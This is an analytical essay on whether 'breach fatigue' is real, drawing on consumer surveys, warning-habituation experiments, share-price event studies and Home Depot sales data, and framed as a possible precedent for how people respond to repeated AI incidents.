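# Data breach fatigue as a precedent for habituation to AI incidents

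## What breach fatigue means and what would show it

Breach fatigue is the claim that people react less to each new data breach because there have been so many. In a data breach, personal data held by an organization reaches unauthorized people, as when thieves copy card numbers from a retailer's payment system. The claim usually concerns customers, though observers have also made it about journalists and investors. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted against the intentions of its users or developers. These incidents also recur, so if repetition weakened the response to breaches, it might weaken the response to AI incidents too. That inference requires evidence that the response to breaches did weaken, which a survey finding that most people do little does not by itself show.

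### How breaches became public

Before 2003, no US state required a company that lost personal data to tell the people affected. On July 1 of that year, according to California State University, Bakersfield's *California SB 1386*, a California law took effect that requires businesses and state agencies to notify any resident whose unencrypted personal information they know or reasonably believe an unauthorized person has acquired. Since 2012, organizations have also had to report any breach involving more than 500 Californians to the state Attorney General (California Attorney General, 2014). Bolson's *If Not All Data Breaches Are Created Equal* describes the California statute as the model for many other states' laws. The last states without a notification law passed one in 2018. These laws led companies to send the breach notification letters that people are supposed to have grown tired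 of.

The latest count comes from *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), a July release by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime. The center tracked 1,803 data compromises and an estimated 471.2 million notices to victims in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,321 compromises in all of 2025. Compromises include leaks, exposures and unknown events as well as confirmed breaches, which made up 1,394 of the 1,803 according to HIPAA Journal (2026). A single incident, at the education platform Canvas, accounts for about 275 million of the notices, and nobody has confirmed how many of those victims live in the United States. Without Canvas, the half-year total is about 196 million notices.

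The numbers of incidents and notices can move in opposite directions. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) lists 3,152 compromises and 1.37 billion notices for 2024. In 2025 compromises rose by about 5 percent while notices fell by more than three-quarters, because no breach that year matched the largest ones of 2024. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. The Center cautions that nobody has audited its data from before 2016 and that reporting was uneven until 2018, so some of the long-run growth comes from increased disclosure.

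The most relevant measure for breach fatigue is how often one person hears of a breach. Of 1,040 consumers the center surveyed for its annual report, 80 percent had received a notice in the previous 12 months, and nearly 40 percent had received three to five. That is a lot of notices compared with 2003, but very few compared with the number of exposures in laboratory studies of habituation.

### The surveys of 2014

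The term came into wider use in 2014. The retailer Target had disclosed the theft of card data from its stores in December 2013, and the home-improvement chain Home Depot disclosed a larger theft in September 2014. An early use appeared between those disclosures in Experian's press release *Top findings from Ponemon Institute study show data breach “fatigue” possibly increasing* (2014). Experian is a credit bureau that also sells notification, call-center and fraud-resolution services to breached companies. It paid the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to carry out the study.

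Ponemon Institute's *The Aftermath of a Data Breach* (2014) covers 797 American adults, about 400 of whom had been through a breach. Of these, 32 percent ignored the notices and did nothing (the figure in the press release is "more than one-third"). The other two-thirds did something, with 29 percent accepting free identity protection, 21 percent contacting the organization and 18 percent following the advice in the notice.

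Only one finding in the study looks much like fatigue in the proper sense of a decline over time. On a separate question, 55 percent had taken no steps to protect themselves from identity theft, up from 49 percent in a similar 2012 survey. This is weak evidence, because with about 400 respondents the sampling error alone is about five points either way, and only 4 percent of the people in the sampling frame gave usable answers. Over the same two years, the share who closely monitored their credit reports rose from 15 to 21 percent. The share of victims who had received more than one notice rose only slightly, from 65 percent in 2012 to 68 percent in 2014.

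The other answers suggest reasons for inaction that don't depend on repeated breaches. About 81 percent of victims had no out-of-pocket costs, and those who did lost about $38 on average. Of the 71 percent who stayed with the company, two-thirds said a comparable company was too hard to find, and 61 percent thought breaches were unavoidable, though repeated breaches may well have encouraged that belief. Few victims seem to have been indifferent. Three-quarters reported stress, and the share who were very or extremely concerned about identity theft rose from 24 percent before the breach to 45 percent after it.

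A second Ponemon survey followed in November 2014, this time for RSA, a security company that sold authentication products. Dark Reading (2014), a security news site, took the results as confirmation of "breach fatigue" because 14 percent of the 1,000 consumers surveyed said that a breach at an institution they dealt with would affect their shopping or banking. But about 49 percent were leaving their debit cards at home more often and paying by credit card. This is an easy and sensible precaution, since a customer can dispute a fraudulent credit card charge before any money leaves the bank account. A question about whether people still shop would not detect this change. RSA's *Despite a Year of Breaches, Consumers' Security Behaviors Unchanged* (2014) highlighted a different figure, the 45 percent who said that retail breaches had no effect on their use of cards.

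Dark Reading also reported a poll of 4,000 consumers by Software Advice, a Gartner subsidiary, in which more people knew of the Target breach than of the bigger, more recent one at Home Depot. Software Advice's researcher suggested that the public had reached "peak breach". The poll does at least compare two breaches, but Target had had almost a year of news coverage by then, and knowing about a breach is not the same as reacting to it.

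Two years later, a study from outside the security business, RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016), found that 11 percent of people who had ever received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company. Ponemon's figure for victims who stayed implies that as many as 29 percent left.

### The objection that it is a myth

Security Magazine's *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue* argues that consumers do care about breaches, and that companies which believe otherwise will handle them badly. Its main evidence is another Experian survey, in which one in five notified consumers had stopped doing business with the company and 72 percent had updated their antivirus software. The article ends by directing readers to Experian's breach services. Experian can profit whether consumers are fatigued or angry, because companies need better notification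 letters to reach the first group and help appeasing the second. The one-in-five rate is also compatible with fatigue, since it was measured only once and might have been higher a few years earlier.

Bolson, a lawyer, accepts that people ignore notices but suspects the notices are to blame, because they look much the same whether the company lost an address or a Social Security number. Two-thirds of the victims in the Experian study wanted a clearer explanation of the harm they faced. The public relations firm Edelman objects that the usual definition of breach fatigue covers only consumers, while regulators have become more willing to punish companies.

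Lopez, in *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*, gives the reasons people took no action after receiving a notice: 48.3 percent cited fatigue, 46.1 percent cited helplessness, 41.6 percent thought the breach was not serious and 36 percent suspected the notice was a scam. The reasons overlap, and helplessness sounds more like resignation (inaction by people who object but believe they cannot change anything) than a worn-out reaction.

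### Four patterns that look alike

Much of this argument conflates patterns that have different causes. The invented numbers below show what percentage of a company's customers leave after each of three equally serious breaches, some years apart.

| Pattern | Customers who leave | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Always small | 2%, 2%, 2% | The reaction is already small at the first breach |
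| Fading | 10% in the first month and almost none by the sixth, each time | The next breach brings back the full reaction |
| Habituation | 10%, 6%, 3% | The reaction returns after a quiet period, or when a breach looks different, even if the stakes are the same |
| Repricing | 10%, 6%, 3% | The reaction follows evidence about cost, and a breach that proves expensive restores it |

Fading is the weakening of people's reaction to a single breach over the following weeks. It is easy to mistake for fatigue because a company's sales or reputation look normal again soon after the scandal. How quickly the reaction fades can depend on how it is measured. In *Customer Privacy Journey*, Chisam, Moffett and Martin (2025) followed customers through three survey waves after the breach that AT&T announced in July 2024. Customers' willingness to recommend the brand fell sharply and then appeared to recover,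 while they grew more exhausted and cynical about privacy.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Repricing is a smaller reaction because observers have learned that breaches usually do little harm. These two are the hardest to tell apart, since both produce reactions that shrink from one breach to the next. The difference matters because someone who has repriced correctly will still respond when a breach is dangerous, while someone who has habituated may not notice the danger.

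No single survey can tell the four apart. Researchers would need data on several breaches, including an early one, with reactions measured the same way each time and some control for what was stolen. Even then, the customers who mind most may leave after the first breach. The average reaction to the second would then be weaker because the remaining customers are more tolerant, even though no individual has changed.

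### What habituation is in the laboratory

Psychologists distinguish habituation, a weaker response to a particular stimulus after many encounters with it, from literal fatigue, which weakens responses to everything. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes a test in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber and did so less often within half an hour. When the researchers moved the light to the rear, the rats responded more than they had at baseline, which they could not have done if they had simply been tired. "Breach fatigue" is therefore an odd name if people use it to mean habituation.

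The experiments closest to the case of breaches concern the warnings that computers show before a risky action. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track activity across people's brains as they looked at such warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual areas had already dropped at the second showing and kept falling with further repetitions, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023). Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

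In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this to a working week. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. On average, participants' eyes rested on 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

The same team then measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had built. Some apps asked for alarming permissions, such as the right to delete the user's photos, and the researchers had told the students to reject those. At the start, the students rejected 87 percent of them. The rate fell to 55 percent among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. At the end, the students still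 rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 on a scale of 7. People can stop acting on a warning while still caring about the risk, so a survey of attitudes alone could miss habituation.

Habituation looks doubtful as an explanation of what people do with breach letters, and repricing or resignation seem likelier. The students saw nearly five warnings per weekday, and part of their attention returned after one night. A person who receives four breach letters a year has months to recover between them. Some habituation does outlast a pause, but the standard description in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* puts the duration at hours, days or weeks. Habituation to breach news is plausible, because headlines arrive far more often than letters, and Korka and colleagues cite evidence that people who learn to ignore a warning on one website also ignore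 similar warnings elsewhere. Bolson's proposal to print notices about Social Security numbers on red paper and notices about passwords on blue would partly test whether people habituate to the letters. The colors would be new to readers but would also indicate the stakes, so a clean test would assign them at random.

### Measuring a reaction in share prices

Surveys record what people say. Most of the stronger evidence on breaches comes from two methods that start from what people did. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. Researchers first take a stretch of ordinary trading days before the event and estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on day *t* is then

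ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + β × Mₜ)

where Rₜ is the share's actual return, Mₜ is the market's return, β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average return on a day when the market stands still. The cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum over the days of the event window:

CAR = Σ ARₜ

For example, a company with α = 0 and β = 1.2 might announce a breach on day 0. The window runs from the day before, in case the news leaked, to the day after.

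| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.2% | −2.0% |
| +1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Sum | | −1.2% | −3.7% | CAR = −2.5% |

The share price fell 3.7 percent, but the market accounts for 1.2 points of that. The remaining 2.5 points are the estimated effect of the announcement, or roughly $250 million for a company worth $10 billion.

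A single CAR is weak evidence. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 points a day, the sum over three days varies by about 2.6 points (1.5 × √3) even without news. Researchers therefore average CARs over many breaches, which reduces the noise to about a quarter of a point for 100 independent breaches. To see whether the market's reaction has weakened, they compare the average CAR of earlier and later years. A move toward zero would fit habituation and repricing equally well, because a share price reflects what investors expect a breach to cost the company, not necessarily how anyone feels about the breach or what the victims lose.

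### Measuring a reaction in behavior

Studies of customers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a retailer loses the card data of some customers but not others, and average monthly spending changes as follows.

| | Before the breach | After the breach | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected customers | $100 | $92 | −$8 |
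| Unaffected customers | $80 | $78 | −$2 |

Affected customers cut their spending by $8 a month, but unaffected customers also cut theirs by $2, perhaps because a holiday season had ended. The estimated effect of the breach is therefore −8 − (−2) = −$6 a month, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole $8 to the breach. The method assumes that, without the breach, both groups' spending would have changed by the same amount, though they need not start at the same level. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' spending moved in parallel for some months beforehand. If unaffected customers read about the breach and cut back too, the estimate will understate the breach's effect.

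A result of −$6 shows that customers reacted to the breach, and repeating the calculation month by month shows whether the reaction fades. Neither measures fatigue across breaches. To test for that, researchers could repeat the calculation for a later breach, or group the customers affected by a single breach by how many notices they had received before. Grouping them this way holds the severity of the breach constant. If first-time recipients cut their spending by $6 and people with several earlier notices cut theirs by only $2, repeated notices could explain the difference. But heavy online shoppers get more notices than other people, and they may have been less easily put off from the start.

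## Share prices of breached companies since the 1990s

If investors had grown used to breaches, the average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of breached companies should have moved toward zero as breaches became common. Researchers have estimated this average many times, but some found that the losses shrank and others that they grew. Estimates from two samples covering the same years can differ as much as estimates from samples taken a decade apart. Many of the studies also include cyberattacks that exposed no data, such as those that take a website offline, so their averages don't measure the effect of data breaches alone.

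### The shift after September 2001

The main early evidence that breaches came to hurt share prices less is from Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), who compared security breaches from before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They measured cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) over the three days centered on the news of each breach, and found that the later breaches cost companies significantly less of their market value. In their view, investors had lowered their estimates of the cost after reading about many breaches that did companies no devastating harm.

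Gordon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Companies may have become better at repairing the damage and recovering from disasters, or investors may have come to believe that customers were less likely to avoid a breached company than before. Either would make this a case of repricing. If the second reason is correct, share prices would also be an indirect sign of breach fatigue, provided that investors were right about customers, which an event study cannot test.

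Better recovery fits the finding that the largest losses followed breaches of availability, in which an attack makes a company's systems unusable. Backups can shorten an outage, but they can't undo the theft of personal data, so the shift may have little to do with data breaches in particular. However, it is uncertain which kind of breach causes the largest losses. In 2003, the same three researchers and Campbell found that only breaches involving unauthorized access to confidential data led to significant losses, as Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues recount in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*.

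September 2001 also came soon after the collapse of the dot-com boom in technology shares. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant average loss across all the breaches it studied, but it did find larger losses during the dot-com era than after it. Investors in that era had valued many internet companies for their expected growth, and *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) found that breaches cost companies more when their market value was high relative to their book value. Part of the drop in losses could therefore reflect a change in how investors valued companies rather than in how they viewed breaches. Kannan and colleagues also detected a negative bias after September 11, which makes that date an awkward place to divide a sample.

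### Losses under the notification laws

Gatzlaff and McCullough studied 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006, all of customers' or employees' personal data, so their sample is closer to the subject of breach fatigue than most. The average effect on share prices was negative, and more markedly so toward the end of the period.

That is the opposite of what fatigue predicts, and it happened while reports of breaches were multiplying. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that thieves had set up false accounts to obtain personal information on what it first estimated were 140,000 people. By the end of 2006 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer nonprofit, had counted more than 440 exposures at companies, universities and government agencies. States pursued disclosure laws more aggressively after ChoicePoint, so investors may have begun to expect higher legal and notification costs.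 Three years is also a short period for finding a trend.

Share price losses after breaches were small even in the 2000s. Tanimura and Wehrly's *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information* reports an average loss of 0.23 percent for 152 incidents between 2000 and 2007. The paper also tested for a reputational penalty, meaning a loss of market value beyond the direct costs of the breach, but found that the total loss was about equal to those costs. Investors seem to have accounted for the direct costs and expected little further damage from customers' distrust.

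In *Time-varying effects of cyberattacks on firm value*, McShane and Nguyen examined 536 cyberattack announcements from 2007 to 2016. Cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) were volatile early in the period, then became increasingly negative, then moderated. Comparing only the middle years with the last years would therefore seem to show fatigue, while comparing the first years with the middle years could suggest the reverse.

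By the end of the 2010s some researchers had concluded that a typical breach hardly matters to investors. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in an LSE summary of *Much Ado about Nothing*, report that breached companies lost less than 0.3 percent of their market value on average in a short window around the disclosure, and that the difference from similar companies without a breach disappeared within days. This recovery shows the reaction to a single breach fading, whereas fatigue would mean weaker reactions to successive breaches. They also found no later difference in revenue, sales growth, return on assets, audit fees or reported weaknesses in financial controls, except after rare catastrophic incidents. If that is right, investors who ignored the typical breach had estimated its cost correctly.

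*Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (Tosun, 2021) found a similarly brief reaction to the first announcements of 58 security breaches between 2004 and 2019. Share prices fell significantly only on the day after the announcement. Over the next five years the companies performed no worse than comparable ones, although their research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay changed.

### Estimates for 2012 to 2022

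Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, make the most direct recent claim that share price reactions to breaches have declined. They studied breaches at S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2021 and found significantly weaker reactions than researchers had reported in the decade before. One older estimate, by Goel and Shawky (2009) and cited by Tosun, is a loss of about 1 percent of market value. New estimates are hard to compare with old ones because the samples and methods also differ. For example, the S&P 500 contains only large companies, while Gatzlaff and McCullough drew on publicly traded companies in general.

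Two studies covering 2012 to 2022 show how much the choice of sample can affect the result. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used 776 news items about attacks on US-listed companies from RepRisk, a database of reports on business conduct. Maréchal and colleagues filtered news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. Both studies used a three-day window and the same model of expected returns, which accounts for company size, book value and market movements. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was −0.30 percent in the RepRisk sample and −0.74 percent in the headline sample.

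The gap of 0.44 points is larger than the average loss in the RepRisk sample, and the passage of time can't explain it. The gap could be due to chance, but then so could a decline of that size between one decade's studies and the next.

Maréchal and colleagues argue that researchers have generally underestimated the role of chance. Averaging over many breaches removes noise only to the extent that the breaches are independent, and similar companies' shares tend to move together. Among the 48 companies in their most complete subsample, the average correlation between the unexplained parts of the returns was just 0.012, but this adds up over many pairs of companies. It multiplies the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) by

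√(1 + (n − 1) × r) = √(1 + 47 × 0.012) ≈ 1.25

where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation. There is a second problem. Share prices often swing more around news of an incident than on ordinary days, so a standard error taken from ordinary days is too small.

The average loss across 126 incidents at these companies was 0.84 percent. The t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −2.6 before any correction, −2.1 after correcting for correlation, and −1.2 after correcting for both problems. Researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as statistically significant. The corrections do not reduce the estimated loss, but they greatly weaken the evidence that the true average differs from zero.

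The same researchers estimated the reaction separately for each year and found no trend. In the full set of 167 incidents, the largest average losses were 1.8 percent in 2021 and 1.7 percent in 2022, and the estimate for 2013 was slightly positive. In the smaller set, the largest loss was in 2018 and the estimate for 2020 was positive. With so few incidents in each year, a modest decline in the reaction over time could easily go unnoticed. Data breaches stood out from other kinds of incident, with an average loss of about 1.3 percent, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

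### First attacks and repeat attacks

Comparing groups within one dataset avoids having to match up different studies. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali divided their news items into first attacks on a company and repeat attacks. The three-day CAR was −0.79 percent for the 192 first attacks and −0.14 percent for the 584 repeats. They report that only the loss after first attacks is statistically significant. That doesn't establish that the two losses differ, which requires a test of the difference itself.

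The printed t-values are enough for a rough test. Dividing each CAR by its t-value gives a standard error of 0.79 / 2.42 = 0.33 points for first attacks and 0.14 / 0.98 = 0.14 points for repeats. If the two groups are independent, the t-value of the gap is

t = (0.79 − 0.14) / √(0.33² + 0.14²) ≈ 1.8

This is slightly below the usual threshold of 2. The table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons. Day 0 is the day of the news, and the t-values of the original averages are in parentheses.

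| Comparison | Window (days) | Average CARs | t-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacks / repeats | −1 to +1 | −0.79% (−2.42) / −0.14% (−0.98) | 1.8 |
| First attacks / repeats | 0 only | −0.25% (−1.34) / −0.12% (−1.70) | 0.7 |
| After early June 2015 / before | −1 to 0 | −0.30% (−2.62) / −0.12% (−0.80) | 1.0 |
| 2012–2019 / 2020–2022 | −1 to +1 | −0.32% (−2.58) / −0.26% (−0.74) | 0.2 |
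| Outlets with wide reach / limited reach | −1 to +1 | −0.41% (−2.58) / −0.05% (−0.19) | 1.2 |
| Small companies / large companies, wide-reach outlets only | −1 to +1 | −0.79% (−2.72) / −0.06% (−0.42) | 2.3 |

The dataset of 776 news items does not show that reactions grew stronger or weaker over calendar time. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali conclude that they grew stronger after the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management in June 2015, because it made investors more aware of the danger. But the difference between the periods before and after that breach is well within the range of chance, partly because only 81 of the items date from before it. There is no real sign of a change after 2019 either. The table uses the two-day window to compare the periods before and after the 2015 breach because the printed three-day figure for the earlier period looks wrong. A CAR of −0.01 percent with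 a t-value of −0.58 implies a standard error of about 0.02 points, compared with 0.15 for the two-day window. The intended figure may have been −0.10.

The difference between first and repeat attacks is more suggestive, though it almost disappears on the day of the news. The t-values may also be somewhat too large, since Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali do not describe a correction like the one Maréchal and colleagues applied. RepRisk's records of cyberattacks begin only in 2011, so a company breached in 2006 and again in 2013 could be misclassified as a first-time victim. Such errors would tend to hide a true difference between the groups.

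Company size could create a false impression that investors get used to repeat breaches. The companies that appear in the news repeatedly are often giants such as Apple and Alphabet, and large companies' share prices moved much less than those of small companies. Of the six comparisons in the table, only the one between small and large companies passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. One such result in six is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to doubt that repetition alone explains the weak reaction to repeat breaches.

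Schatz and Bashroush's *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value* compares share price reactions to earlier and later breaches at the same 25 companies, each with two usable breaches between 2005 and 2013. From two days before each event to two days after, the cumulative abnormal return averaged −2.38 percent for the earlier breaches and −0.16 percent for the later ones.

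Much of that difference comes from one company. The hotel group Wyndham lost 22 percent around its earlier breach in February 2009, when the financial crisis was making share prices volatile. Without Wyndham, the average for the earlier breaches is −1.55 percent. A test that ranks the differences, and so gives less weight to extreme values, produced a p-value of 0.074, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The number of companies whose shares underperformed hardly changed, from 18 of the 25 at the earlier breach to 16 at the later one. The earlier breach was not necessarily a company's first.

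Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that investors react less to a company's later breaches. They don't show that investors have become less sensitive to breaches in general, since a company's first breach may still get the full reaction. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that companies restore confidence after a first attack by replacing managers and changing their policies, which would give investors a sensible reason to worry less about the next one.

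### Why later reactions might be smaller

Repricing has the most direct support, because share prices seem to follow costs. Tanimura and Wehrly found that share-price losses roughly matched the direct costs of a breach, and Richardson and colleagues found that the typical breach did no lasting damage to the company. Expensive breaches still moved prices. In *Are Shareholders Indifferent To Data Breaches?*, Islam and Walter describe an analysis of 92 large breaches from 2015 to 2020, most of which had little or no effect on share prices. The exceptions included the breaches at Equifax and Capital One, which exposed both financial and personally identifiable information central to the business. Habituated investors might have been slow to notice these cases too.

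Islam and Walter suggest that investors may have "learned" to ignore breaches by watching how share prices moved after earlier ones. They also say investors may consider the costs immaterial, perhaps because companies carry insurance. The data they describe can't separate these explanations. If investors did learn to ignore breaches, they must once have expected them to cost more, and there is little evidence of this expectation apart from the disputed shift in 2001. The average loss of 0.23 percent in 2000 to 2007 and the loss of 0.30 percent in 2012 to 2022 would fit a reaction that was always small.

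Investors also seem to react less to an attack when they already expected poor security, because they learn less from the news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that, other things equal, companies with above-median scores for their data privacy policies lost about 1.5 points more after an attack than companies with lower scores.

A related possibility is that investors expect breaches more than they used to. A share price already contains some allowance for breaches that have not happened yet. If a breach would cost a share of the company's value c, and investors believe it will happen with probability p, the price is already lower by p × c. The announcement then removes only the rest:

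fall on the news = (1 − p) × c

A company's share price falls less on news of a breach if investors already expected one, even if they think it will cost the company just as much. If a breach costs 1 percent of the company's value, the share price falls by 0.95 percent if investors had thought the breach 5 percent likely, but by 0.6 percent if they had thought it 40 percent likely. Anticipation alone probably does not explain the whole gap between first and repeat attacks. For it to reduce the loss from 0.79 percent to 0.14 percent, investors would have to consider the repeat attack more than 80 percent likely.

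The mix of breaches may have changed as well. Notification laws and automated news databases bring many minor incidents into the later samples. If serious breaches always lowered share prices by 3 percent and minor ones had no effect, a drop in the proportion of serious breaches from a half to a tenth would reduce the average loss from 1.5 to 0.3 percent, even if investors reacted to each kind as before. In the RepRisk sample, only 18 of the 776 news items have a severity rating above the lowest level. The average loss on the day of the news was 0.50 percent for those 18 and 0.14 percent for the rest, but 18 events are too few for a firm conclusion.

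The average fall was much larger in a sample of important incidents. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) covers 54 incidents that US-listed companies disclosed under Item 1.05, a heading in their regulatory filings for cybersecurity incidents they judge material to investors. The average return over seven days was −3.07 percent. This return was not adjusted for overall market movements, so part of the fall may reflect the market. Returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points, so the plausible range for the average is roughly −0.5 to −5.6 percent. Still, the result suggests that investors continue to care about at least some cyberattacks.

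Percentage losses can also shrink as companies grow. A breach that costs $100 million lowers the value of a $10 billion company by 1 percent, but that of a $200 billion company by only 0.05 percent. The average market value in the RepRisk sample is $206 billion, a figure raised by a few very large companies. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali multiply this average by the average percentage loss to get a loss of $309 million per company on the day of the news. That probably overstates the typical loss, since most of the companies are much smaller than the average and the largest companies' shares seem to fall by less.

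Gatzlaff and McCullough also found smaller percentage losses at larger companies. Tosun found the opposite in a much smaller sample limited to intentional attacks. Large companies may lose less than small ones in the average incident but more in a major hack that draws wide attention.

Companies may also weaken the share price reaction to a breach by choosing when to announce it. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied US announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the news was each day. Share prices fell on average, but less on busy news days, according to a release from the Technical University of Munich (2022). Strategic timing appeared to be most common for severe breaches and those involving health data, financial data or login credentials (INFORMS, *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations,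 Transparency for Consumers*). Foerderer and Schuetz therefore want lawmakers to shorten the disclosure deadline from 30 days to three.

*When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business* (Corzo, 2023) cites Schuetz's example of Facebook, which announced breaches during Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings. One coincidence doesn't prove intent, and the pattern across many announcements is stronger evidence.

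Timing can explain a decline over the years only if more companies began announcing breaches on busy news days or the news became more crowded. But the effect of timing is hard to explain if investors respond only to what a breach will cost the company. That cost hardly depends on the day's other news, so they should react about equally on busy and quiet days. Some of the reaction seems to depend on attention. Tosun likewise found that Google searches for the affected companies rose around the announcement, while searches for comparable companies did not.

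There is less evidence that the prominence of the outlet matters. In the RepRisk sample, attacks reported by outlets with wide reach led to larger losses over three days, but the difference is not significant, and losses on the day of the news were almost the same (0.15 and 0.16 percent). Maréchal and colleagues found no clear difference between news that first appeared on Reuters, Twitter or another source. More severe breaches may also get wider coverage, since editors choose which breaches to report.

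### What a share price leaves out

Charoen and Khern-am-nuai interpret the weaker market reaction as confirmation that consumers have changed their view of breaches. They assume that customers' feelings change what they buy and that investors predict those purchases correctly.

Customers' anger often doesn't reduce a company's profits, because customers with nowhere else to go keep paying. Investors then have little reason to sell. Many victims in the Ponemon Institute's 2014 survey gave the lack of alternatives as a reason for staying. The share price may also fall sharply when customers don't care about a breach, if a regulator is about to impose a large fine. The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is therefore an unreliable measure of how angry customers are.

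Share prices also leave out most of the harm to victims. When a thief uses stolen data to open an account in someone's name, the company that lost the data usually doesn't pay for the resulting losses. Islam and Walter put the annual cost of identity fraud at $16.9 billion, and argue that boards focus on their own company's costs and ignore the damage that stolen data does elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues say the burden of breaches falls mainly on private citizens and the wider economy.

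Sales are this research's closest measure of how customers reacted. In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya and colleagues found that attacks in which thieves took personal financial information led to lower share prices and, at large companies and retailers, slower sales growth. Some customers may well have left or spent less. But total sales include purchases by people whose data was not stolen, and the slower growth could also have resulted from the cut in investment that the researchers observed after the same attacks.

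## Home Depot and a food delivery platform: what customers did with their money

Records of card payments, store visits and website activity track individual customers' behavior more closely than a company's total sales do. In most of these records, customers reacted modestly to a breach, often by changing how they paid or shopped rather than leaving, and the reaction weakened within months.

### A rival store within three miles

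On September 2, 2014, the security journalist Brian Krebs revealed that thieves had been stealing card data from Home Depot. For several months, the thieves had used malware on store registers to copy credit and debit card numbers, about 56 million by the company's later estimate. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, looked for an effect on sales. They used one large US bank's records of debit card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores in five states. The records cover 20 weeks, including nine before the week of the disclosure.

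The researchers had no obvious comparison group. The breach affected all the stores at once, and comparing sales before and after it would have mixed its effect with seasonal changes. Comparing Home Depot with Lowe's, its main competitor, would have exaggerated Home Depot's losses, because customers who left Home Depot would probably have gone to Lowe's.

Hydari and colleagues instead compared Home Depot stores with each other. Of these, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles, usually less than 15 minutes' extra drive, and 114 did not. This tests whether customers stay because they have nowhere else to go, as many victims in the Ponemon Institute's 2014 survey said. If angry customers stayed for that reason, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business than the others once the breach became public. If customers didn't mind enough to drive a few more minutes, sales should have changed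 by about the same amount in both groups.

The researchers measured sales in logarithms, so a change of −0.05 means a fall of about 5 percent whether a store is large or small. The difference-in-differences estimate was 0.00 for sales and 0.01 for the number of visits. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the disclosure.

### How much the null result rules out

An estimate of zero can mean that the breach had no effect, or that the data were too noisy to reveal one. The standard error for log sales was 0.09, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of

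0.00 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.18 to +0.18

That range is equivalent to −16 to +19 percent. Stores near a Lowe's could have lost a tenth of their sales relative to other stores without the researchers detecting it. The table applies the same calculation to visits and to other definitions of a nearby store.

| Outcome | Distance that counts as near | Stores near a Lowe's / others | Estimate (standard error) | 95 percent interval |
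|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 3 miles | 188 / 114 | 0.01 (0.03) | −5% to +7% |
| Sales | 3 miles | 188 / 114 | 0.00 (0.09) | −16% to +19% |
| Sales | 1 mile | 114 / 188 | 0.03 (0.08) | −12% to +21% |
| Sales | 2 miles | 154 / 148 | −0.04 (0.08) | −18% to +12% |
| Sales | 6 miles | 250 / 52 | 0.01 (0.13) | −22% to +30% |

The estimate for visits is much more informative, probably because a count of visits doesn't depend on the size of each purchase. It rules out a relative fall of more than about 5 percent. Changing the distance adds little, since the purchases are the same and the intervals are about as wide or wider. Hydari and colleagues also divided the stores into four groups by their earlier sales. For one group the interval runs from −36 to +57 percent, so finding no effect there is almost no evidence that there was none.

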